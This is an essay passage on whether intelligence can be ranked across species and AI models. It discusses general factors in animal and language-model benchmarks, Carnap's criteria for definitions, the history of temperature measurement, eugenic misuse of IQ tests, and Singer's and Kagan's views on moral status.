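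Ilić and Gignac list similar findings for orangutans, dogs and deer. In *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024) make a case for a general factor in honeybees. They argue that a general factor in such a small brain counts against theories that specialised mental modules evolved before general ability. If they are right, a general factor doesn't require a large brain or anything like human reasoning.

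Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik (2017) reviewed the animal studies and found them consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They warned that researchers who find a statistical factor still have to show that it reflects intelligence and not, say, how calm an animal is in a test.

Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020) added to the doubt when they pooled 555 correlations between cognitive tasks in animals and found an average of only about 0.19. With correlations that low, total scores on two different lists of ten tests would correlate at about 0.7, compared with 0.89 for people. The choice of tasks therefore matters considerably more when ranking animals within a species than when ranking people.

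None of these studies ranks one species above another, which would require treating each species as a single test-taker. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) did this for 62 primate species, using reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and the extraction of hidden food. Species with more reports of one kind tended to have more of the others, even after adjusting for how much scientists had studied each species. Ranking species requires this kind of correlation. But all five behaviors are things that primates do, and three of them are much easier for an animal with hands.

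The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in the 1980s that comparisons between species were much less reliable than they looked. An animal may fail a task because it can't see the signal well, can't make the required movement or doesn't want the reward. How the experimenter presents the task matters too, as with Chesler's kittens and the lever. Macphail proposed the null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, and argued for keeping it until evidence refutes it. He made an exception for humans because of language.

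If he was right, a cat and a goldfish are equally intelligent, and only the person ranks higher. Critics could reply that the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute, because someone can always suggest another reward or another way of presenting the task. That complaint is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who claims, based on a few tests, that a cat is more intelligent than a goldfish.

### Why g can't rank a cat against a person

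Even a perfect g factor in cats and another in people wouldn't show which species is more intelligent. The following scores are invented.

| | Catching mice | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 75 | 15 |
| Cat 2 | 80 | 20 |
| Cat 3 | 85 | 25 |
| Person 1 | 5 | 75 |
| Person 2 | 10 | 80 |
| Person 3 | 15 | 85 |

The two skills correlate perfectly among the cats and among the people. Cat 3 and Person 3 each outperform the rest of their group at both tasks, so they rank first in their groups under any weighting of the tasks. The choice of task doesn't affect the ranking within either species.

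But across all six, the correlation is strongly negative. The middle cat ranks above the middle person whenever catching mice counts for more than 6/13 of the total, or about 46%. The original dispute about how much catching mice should count therefore still matters for ranking cats against people, even though it doesn't affect the ranking within either species.

A correlation depends only on how members of a group differ from the group's average. If every cat became 50 points better at catching mice, each cat would stay at the same distance from the average cat, and the correlation among cats would not change. A g score likewise measures how far someone is above or below the average of the people tested. A cat two standard deviations above the average cat scores +2 and a person one below the average person scores −1, but these scores can't be compared because they are measured from different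 averages.

Spearman's answer therefore depends on a choice of population instead of a choice of tasks. That is usually harmless when psychologists compare one adult with another, but it is the central problem in the mouse objection, which involves comparing members of different populations.

### One factor among AI models

The first studies of whether AI models' abilities go together, which used benchmarks in place of mental tests, disagreed. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. These factors weren't independent. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

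A year later, Ilić and Gignac found one strong general factor in 591 models on 12 tests, along with a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, more than g accounts for in people. They had started with 3,862 models and removed near-copies, partly by comparing the models' names. Less strict filters, which left 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, a distinction Gignac had drawn with Szodorai.

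The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement over the number of factors partly to the choice of tests, which may cover too few aspects of intelligence. Psychologists took decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people, and AI may need a different set.

More recent studies mostly support a single dominant factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one, though it did not explain some of the links between particular benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer's figure was 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks.

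The research organisation Epoch AI uses this pattern to give each model one number, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−b(C − D))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *b* is how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. If *b* is 0.1, a model ten points more capable should get 73%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available scores, so it can compare models that took different tests. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

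This makes the index less arbitrary than a simple average, because nobody sets the difficulties by hand. But Epoch AI still chooses the benchmarks, and it looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. In its *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks is 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding. Even so, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A chess program would therefore score low on the index, much as it does on Legg and Hutter's measure.

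The size of a gap on the index is harder to interpret than its direction. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says that in theory a ten-point rise is equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the statistical model's assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ. The step from an IQ of 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. If so, the index can show that one model is ahead of another, but not that one gap is twice as large as another.

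### Who comes first

High correlations don't settle the order of the best models. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, studied 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They measured how many independent dimensions the scores had with the formula

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₆)²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₆²),

where each λ is the amount of variation along one dimension. The result is 1 if all the variation lies along a single dimension and 6 if it is spread evenly over six. The leaderboard scored 1.7. Two of its benchmarks, one of difficult reasoning tasks and one of academic questions, correlated at 0.96 and so counted nearly the same ability twice.

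Even so, when Sha and Zhao weighted the six benchmarks at random, a different model came first 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights was only 441st in mathematics. So the top place can depend on the choice of weights even when the benchmarks produce mostly the same ranking.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found something similar on the same leaderboard, using data on more than 4,000 models. They estimated each model's general factor while allowing for differences between contributors and training methods, and compared the result with the published ranking. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A general factor is therefore good evidence that a strong model is better than a weak one, but poor evidence about which of two strong models is better.

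### Models that learned from the same data

The general factor in AI models may have less to do with intelligence than with how developers make them. For example, a developer might train three models on one, two and three trillion words from the same mix of texts, including law and chemistry. The models trained on more words will probably be better at both subjects. Scores in law and chemistry will then correlate strongly, even if learning law doesn't help a model with chemistry. Adding a fourth model, trained only on law, would weaken the correlation.

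Release date also makes scores on different benchmarks correlate, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose with release date and removed that trend. The first dimension's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive, so shared progress over time is only part of the explanation. But removing the trend doesn't correct for differences in size and amount of training, which can exist even between models released in the same month.

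Model size seems to matter a great deal. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose steadily with the number of parameters, and that this relationship was very stable. Most abilities specific to one benchmark had much weaker or less stable links to size. They also point out that many entries on the leaderboard are variants of a few base models. If a family of 50 near-copies is good at both law and chemistry, that is closer to one piece of evidence that the two abilities go together than to 50.

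Models from different companies also resemble each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and names overlapping training data as one possible cause. Part of this agreement is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. The result concerns similarity between models, not between tasks, but it suggests that leading models are much less varied than the number of companies implies.

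Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay separately for each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

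In Epoch AI's own data, the main dimension accounted for about half of the variation. A second, much weaker dimension separated models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. These models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become equally good at mathematics. The evidence is slight because the second dimension was barely stronger than chance would produce.

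Krakauer argues that the general factor is now breaking up as developers build models specialised for reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first dimension's share fell from 92% for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, but the later group contained only four models, and Krakauer calls the finding provisional. He also removed the general factor and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The method nearly guarantees this result, so it is weak evidence of specialisation. When five benchmarks depend about equally on the general factor, what is left of each model's scores adds up to roughly zero, and the average correlation has to be close to −1/4.

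There is better evidence that the correlation between abilities depends on the population tested. Sha and Zhao found that scores in mathematics and in reasoning about stories correlated at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to differences in model size. Within the smaller group, no single score can represent both skills well, because if two tests correlate at *r*, no score can correlate with both at more than √((1 + *r*)/2), which is 0.42 here. For two typical human tests with a correlation of 0.45, the limit is 0.85.

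### People and models on one scale

Real comparisons between people and AI resemble the invented table of cats and people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) tries to place nine groups of people, from the average person to committees of experts, on the same scale as AI models. Most people get nearly perfect scores on abstract puzzles like those in the first ARC test but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. No single index can reproduce both orders, so the paper's single-scale version leaves out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

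They then replaced the single scale with four. As of late August 2026, the leading models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge, while human experts were ahead on abstract puzzles. On the third scale, for long practical tasks, models had reached roughly the level of a skilled generalist. The fourth consisted mainly of older question-answering tests that nobody had given to the newest models.

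These four scales do not establish how many abilities there are. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the calculations produced a single set of scales only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill and that newer models tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The reversal between puzzles and science questions is more secure because it appears in the scores themselves. To say whether a person or a model is more intelligent overall, someone would have to decide how much weight to give new puzzles relative to science questions.

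## When a chosen definition is arbitrary, and what moral weight it has

Every definition discussed so far leaves someone to choose something, whether tasks, weights, a reference machine, a baseline or a population. The parity argument concludes that the definition is therefore arbitrary. Whether that follows depends on what "arbitrary" means, because people use the word for quite different choices:

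- Someone chooses without any reason, for example by drawing a task out of a hat.
- Someone chooses for a purpose. A farmer who is tired of mice rates cats by how many they catch, and with another purpose would rate them differently.
- Nature doesn't settle the choice. People in Britain drive on the left and people in France on the right, and no fact about roads makes either country wrong.

The parity argument works only if the choice was made without any reason, since step 5 says that nothing justifies the task except the ranking people wanted. The results about reference machines support the weaker charge that there is no mathematical basis for singling out one machine. A choice can still be reasonable without such a basis. For example, every country has a good reason to pick a side of the road to drive on, although either side would do.

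Two definitions of intelligence can serve a purpose equally well but rank a cat and a person in opposite orders. Anyone who then reports just one ranking as the truth has no reason for preferring it. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is also arbitrary, but it is harmless because cars reach the same places either way.

### Carnap's four criteria

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described how to choose a definition well when no definition is simply correct. His method, which he called *explication*, replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for a particular use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of the word "planet", which astronomers redefined in 2006. They decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto stopped being a planet, but the other eight kept their status.

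Carnap judged a new concept by four criteria:

- *Similarity to ordinary use.* It should cover most of the cases for which people used the old word.
- *Exactness.* It should have clear enough rules that people can tell when it applies.
- *Fruitfulness.* It should help people state general laws or prove theorems.
- *Simplicity.* It should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

A new definition doesn't have to match the old concept perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* repeats the example of whales, which people once counted as fish. Biologists stopped doing so because a narrower concept of fish was more useful in their research. This weakens the absurd-ranking argument, because a definition that ranks cats above people might still be worth adopting, but only if it is useful enough to make up for the surprise.

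The table applies the criteria to three of the definitions. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Criterion | Catches mice | Compresses data | Achieves goals in many environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Poor, since cats outrank people | Mixed, since gzip outranks an unaided person | Fairly good, apart from cases like the lookup table |
| Exactness | High, once someone fixes the barn and the hours | High for a given file and scoring rule | Low in words; the formula is exact for a given reference machine, but nobody can compute it |
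| Fruitfulness | Low, since it predicts little except dead mice | High in the theory of prediction, with some evidence from language models | Moderate, with theorems about ideal agents but few practical measurements |
| Simplicity | High | High | A short formula that needs a lot of theory |

Someone still has to choose how to weigh these criteria, and the parity argument can be made about that choice too, but it is much weaker. Catching mice has no clear advantage over compression except perhaps simplicity, which Carnap used only to decide between candidates that were otherwise about equal. Almost any sensible weighting therefore ranks catching mice below compression.

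Choosing between compression and achieving goals is harder. A developer who wants a quick check on a language model has reason to prefer compression, while someone who wants a theory of agents has reason to prefer achieving goals. Carnap would have let both keep their definitions, because he thought one concept could have several explications for different purposes.

People who apply the criteria to intelligence also tend to arrive at their own definitions. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, used them to argue that intelligence is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, partly to match how people use "intelligence" for animals and human experts. Chen (2026) applies the same four criteria to six definitions, finds the existing ones too centred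 on humans for fair comparisons with AI, and proposes another. The criteria rule out some definitions but leave a good deal to the judgment of whoever applies them.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so they disappear when people use better terms. Carnap's reply seems right about some puzzles, but Strawson's objection is persuasive when people want to act on the answer. An exact file size doesn't help someone who asks whether a pig is smarter than a cat because they are wondering whether to eat the pig. Brun (2016) draws a related distinction between re-engineering a concept to advance a theory and doing so for other purposes.

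### How temperature got its scale

Carnap noticed that scientific concepts often start as a category ("warm"), become a comparison ("warmer") and end as a number ("25 degrees"). He didn't expect every psychological concept to reach the numerical stage. Temperature reached it even though people had no way to check their first thermometers.

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker kept his own standards, without reference to anyone else's. Makers later came to mark their instruments at the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the space between into equal steps, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). But different liquids expand differently, as readings in NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, illustrate.

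| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 0°C | 0°C |
| 25°C | 22°C | 5°C |
| 50°C | 44°C | 26°C |
| 75°C | 70°C | 57°C |
| 100°C | 100°C | 100°C |

To find out which liquid expands evenly, someone would need to know the true temperatures, and for that they would need a thermometer they already trusted.

Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circularity in 1772 by mixing freezing and boiling water in known proportions and calculating how hot the mixture should be. On a scale where water boils at 80, a mixture calculated to be at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. De Luc took this as strong support for mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and the chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption.

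In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5°C and another, made with a different glass, read 354°C. Two air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. This was a good reason to stop relying on mercury at high temperatures, though it didn't prove that air gave the true temperature.

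Agreement between different types of instrument helped too. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo describes how Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer and several alcohol thermometers, which all gave about −40°C. Physicists eventually had to decide that the agreement was good enough, which Granados Mateo calls "not arbitrary judgement, but trained judgement".

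Theory came last, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the physics of heat engines to define a temperature scale that doesn't depend on any particular substance. If an ideal engine takes in 400 joules from a hot body and gives out 300 to a cold one, their absolute temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3, whatever fluid the engine uses. Thomson and James Joule then connected this scale to real gas thermometers. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is still arbitrary, but it never affects which of two things is hotter.

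### Where intelligence differs

The history of temperature measurement shows that a measure can begin with a poorly justified choice and become well justified later. A defender of intelligence tests could hope for the same. Within the human population, they have something like Regnault's result, because long lists of mental tests rank people in much the same order.

But the mercury, alcohol and water thermometers in the table put the baths in the same order and differed only in the spacing between them, while catching mice and solving puzzles put cats and people in opposite orders. A thermometer can also get the order wrong. Water shrinks as it warms from 0°C to 4°C, so a water thermometer falls when it should rise. Physicists can show the error by putting two bodies together and seeing which one warms the other. Nobody knows of a similar test that would show whether a cat or a person is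 more intelligent.

Regnault was also lucky. As NYU's notes point out, several types of thermometer might each have been perfectly consistent but disagreed with the others, and his test couldn't have chosen between them. Measures of intelligence are in roughly that position once the comparison includes cats, compressors and language models. Researchers can get the same result each time they repeat a measurement, but different measures still put different candidates first.

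Thermodynamics defined temperature independently of the liquid in the thermometer, so Kelvin's ratio of 4 to 3 between two temperatures is the same for every fluid. Intelligence has no comparable theory. The formula for universal intelligence mentions no particular task, but it depends on the choice of reference machine, and changing that machine can reverse a ranking.

Such a theory may still be possible, even if we can't predict it now, just as Halley couldn't have predicted thermodynamics. But the hope of a future theory doesn't justify a ranking today, and the theory might not produce a single quantity. When Carnap tried to define "confirmation", he found that scientists used the word both for how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis and for how much the evidence raises its probability. A scratching noise might raise the probability of mice in a barn from 1% to 10%, which supports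 the idea that there are mice but leaves it unlikely. "Intelligence" may similarly cover several things that need separate measures, such as how much a system can do and how quickly it learns.

### Do people simply expect to come first?

Without an independent check on the order, the objection depends on people's confidence that they are more intelligent than cats. A *debunking argument* tries to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. Applied to step 3 of the mice argument, it goes like this:

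1. People believe that they are more intelligent than cats because they expect to come first.
2. They would expect this whether or not it was true.
3. So their belief is no evidence that the cat's top rank is absurd.

The first premise has some support. In The American Scholar's *Are You Smarter Than My Cat?*, Jess Love notes that humans design and run all the intelligence tests, sometimes badly. Researchers have used mirrors made for humans to test whether elephants recognise themselves, and human faces to test how well other primates recognise faces. People's opinions of pets can be just as self-centred. IAI's *How Smart is Your Pet?* says that people who call a dog breed highly intelligent often mean that it is obedient, and mentions a book of IQ tests for cats whose first question is whether the cat eats on a regular schedule.

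The best reply is to leave people out of the comparison. If intelligence were skill at catching mice, a cat that catches five mice a night would lose all its intelligence if it hurt its paw and could catch none. A spring trap that catches six a night would be more intelligent than any healthy cat that catches five. Both results are absurd for reasons unrelated to human vanity, so we have good grounds for rejecting the definition even if people can't be trusted to rank themselves.

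The history of temperature suggests a second reply, that a judgement can be biased and correctable and still be a reasonable place to begin. NYU's study questions on Chang's book mention a demonstration in which someone puts one hand in cold water and the other in hot, then both in lukewarm water, which feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. People therefore rightly trust a thermometer over their hands. Yet the first thermometer makers had to start from sensation, and they would have thrown out an instrument that read higher in snow than in a fire.

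These replies defend the judgement that intelligence isn't the ability to catch mice. They give less support to the claim that people rank above cats on a single scale, because the example of the cat with a sore paw isn't evidence about that. The debunking argument doesn't support the mouse-catching definition, since doubting that people rank first gives no reason to think that cats do. The argument is strongest when a ranking is close and the judges stand to gain from it, such as when a nation compares its own people with foreigners.

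### A word that also praises

Calling someone intelligent describes what they can do and is usually also a compliment. Philosophers call "intelligence" a *thick concept*, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, argues that people have used its evaluative side to justify power over others. Aristotle held that some people lacked reason and were slaves by nature. From the seventeenth century, Europeans made similar claims about the people they conquered and enslaved. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", believed that the poor were poor because they were intellectually inferior, and wanted to discourage them from having children.

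In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet designed a test to find children who needed special education, and didn't intend it for fine rankings. A group of American psychologists active in the eugenics movement adapted it to measure what they took to be innate ability. They persuaded the US Army to test 1.75 million recruits during the First World War, using the tests that led to Boring's slogan. In 1923 one of the group, Carl Brigham, published a book that used the results to rank races, with "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. According to Cave, the book contributed to racial segregation and to much stricter immigration laws. Brigham later admitted that his analysis was baseless.

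A serious danger with definitions chosen for one purpose is that people will use them for another. Binet had a good reason to use his tasks to find children who needed help, but that reason didn't justify using them to decide who could enter the United States. The change of purpose is easy to miss because "intelligent" is a word of praise, so a low score seems to measure a person's worth when it only measures how they did on certain tasks.

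Cave takes no position on whether the modern science of general intelligence is sound, and he doesn't want people to give up the word "intelligence". That restraint is sensible, because a measure can be accurate even if people also use it to do harm. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which examines definitions of artificial general intelligence, similarly treats the values in a definition as choices on which people can legitimately disagree, not as flaws.

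Cave also argues that if machines became more intelligent than people, anyone who thinks superior intelligence gives a right to rule would have to hand over power to the machines or abandon that principle.

### Equal interests or graded status

Brigham's policies would have been wrong even if his ranking had been accurate. One explanation comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues in *All Animals Are Equal* (1974) and later work that an interest counts equally whoever has it. He writes in *The Animal Liberation Movement* that if the demand for equality depended on everyone having the same abilities, we would have to give it up, because abilities obviously differ. For Singer, equality is a rule about how to treat people, not a claim about what they are like. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who had doubts about the intellect of Black people and hoped to be proved wrong, but thought that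 their rights didn't depend on their talents.

Singer extends the rule to animals. *Study Guide Peter Singer's Animal Liberation* quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby, and that the question is whether a being can suffer. So anyone who discounts a cat's pain because the cat is less intelligent must also discount a baby's pain, or find another difference between them.

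Intelligence can still matter indirectly. A person who understands a diagnosis may dread the illness for weeks, while a cat with the same illness won't. But a lack of understanding can also make an experience worse, because nobody can tell the cat that its visit to the vet will be over in ten minutes. Equal consideration requires people to look at what each individual feels and wants, which often leads to different treatment.

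Shelly Kagan calls Singer's position *unitarianism*, because it gives all beings that count morally a single status. Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book *How to Count Animals, more or less*, defends a hierarchy instead. His main argument has two premises:

1. The features that make a being count morally come in degrees.
2. Unless something prevents it, a being that has more of those features counts for more.

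People have more developed mental lives than other animals, so Kagan concludes that people count for more, and that some animals count for more than others. If a person's status is 1 and a cow's is 0.4, one person's pain counts for more than the same pain in each of two cows, but for less than the same pain in each of three.

A second argument concerns distribution, and mice are the usual example. A mouse's life contains far less well-being than most people's. If mice had the same status as people, anyone who wanted to help the worst off would apparently have to transfer enormous resources to mice. Kagan considers that absurd. He may be right, but this is another argument from an absurd result, and the people judging the result are the ones who would have to give up the resources. The transfer may also seem absurd for a simpler reason, such as that people know very little about how to make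 wild mice happier.

Kagan admits that his view has uncomfortable implications. There could be superior beings who count for more than people. Humans with very severe cognitive impairments might count for less than other humans, although he thinks their status is somewhat higher because they could have been persons. Ordinary adults might also differ slightly in status, because their mental capacities differ.

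His answer to this last problem is that moral rules have to suit the people who use them. Nobody can reliably assess the capacities of every individual they meet, so the best rules would probably recognise only about half a dozen levels and normally assign a whole species to one of them. All ordinary adults would then share a level. To illustrate, and with a warning that he knows too little about animals, Kagan suggests the following levels below that of persons:

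- dolphins, whales, squid and great apes
- dogs, pigs and parrots
- rabbits, cows and squirrels
- other birds, fish and reptiles
- insects and spiders

Critics reject Kagan's premises. *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (2020), a review essay, disputes his account of what moral standing is ultimately based on. A unitarian can ask why an ability that does not affect how much something hurts should affect how much the hurt matters. That seems the hardest question for Kagan, at least about pain. But he does not think that a lower status excuses how people treat animals now, which he calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

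### Nothing smarter than my cat

Jess Love based her diet on a ranking of this kind. She stopped eating anything "smarter than my cat", which in her judgement ruled out cephalopods and every mammal except rodents. She added octopuses at the last minute because of a magazine article. When friends objected that a cow couldn't possibly be smarter than a cat, Love answered that she had sorted the animals by gut feeling and had no idea how anyone could know.

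Love's rule shows how the meanings of "arbitrary" can combine. Its purpose is to harm fewer animals that matter, but she had no particular reason to draw the line at her own cat. The rule also conflicts with Kagan's list, which ranks squirrels equal to cows and parrots above both. Her rule protects cows but allows eating squirrels, parrots and mice.

Singer's view makes most of this ranking unnecessary. To decide whether to eat a chicken, a person needs to know how much it suffers and what it wants, and a chicken can suffer whether or not it is smarter than a cat. A dispute over the definition of intelligence matters only so far as it concerns a specific ability that affects the chicken's interests, such as dreading what is coming. Researchers can study that ability without giving the chicken an overall intelligence score.

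Kagan holds that an animal below the line still counts, so the number of animals matters too. Suppose a hundred chickens provide as much meat as one cow, and each animal suffers equally. Someone who switches from beef to chicken does less harm only if a chicken's status is less than a hundredth of a cow's. Love's rule could therefore make things worse even if she is right that cows are smarter than chickens.

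Kagan's view is also much more vulnerable to disputes about definitions. It doesn't strictly need the word "intelligence", because status depends on whichever mental capacities matter morally. But if those capacities don't form a single scale, someone has to decide how much planning counts compared with, say, emotional attachment. Carnap's criteria can't settle that, because a concept that is useful for predicting behaviour may have no moral importance. Kagan therefore needs a moral argument for the weights when comparing two animals, unless one ranks at least as high as the other on every relevant capacity.

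Broad levels make small disagreements irrelevant for most species but magnify them for species near a boundary. If adjacent levels have a status of 0.6 and 0.4, moving pigs from the higher to the lower cuts the weight given to every pig's pain by a third. Kagan thinks people left to judge for themselves would routinely place animals far too low, so his view seems to favour the higher level in doubtful cases.
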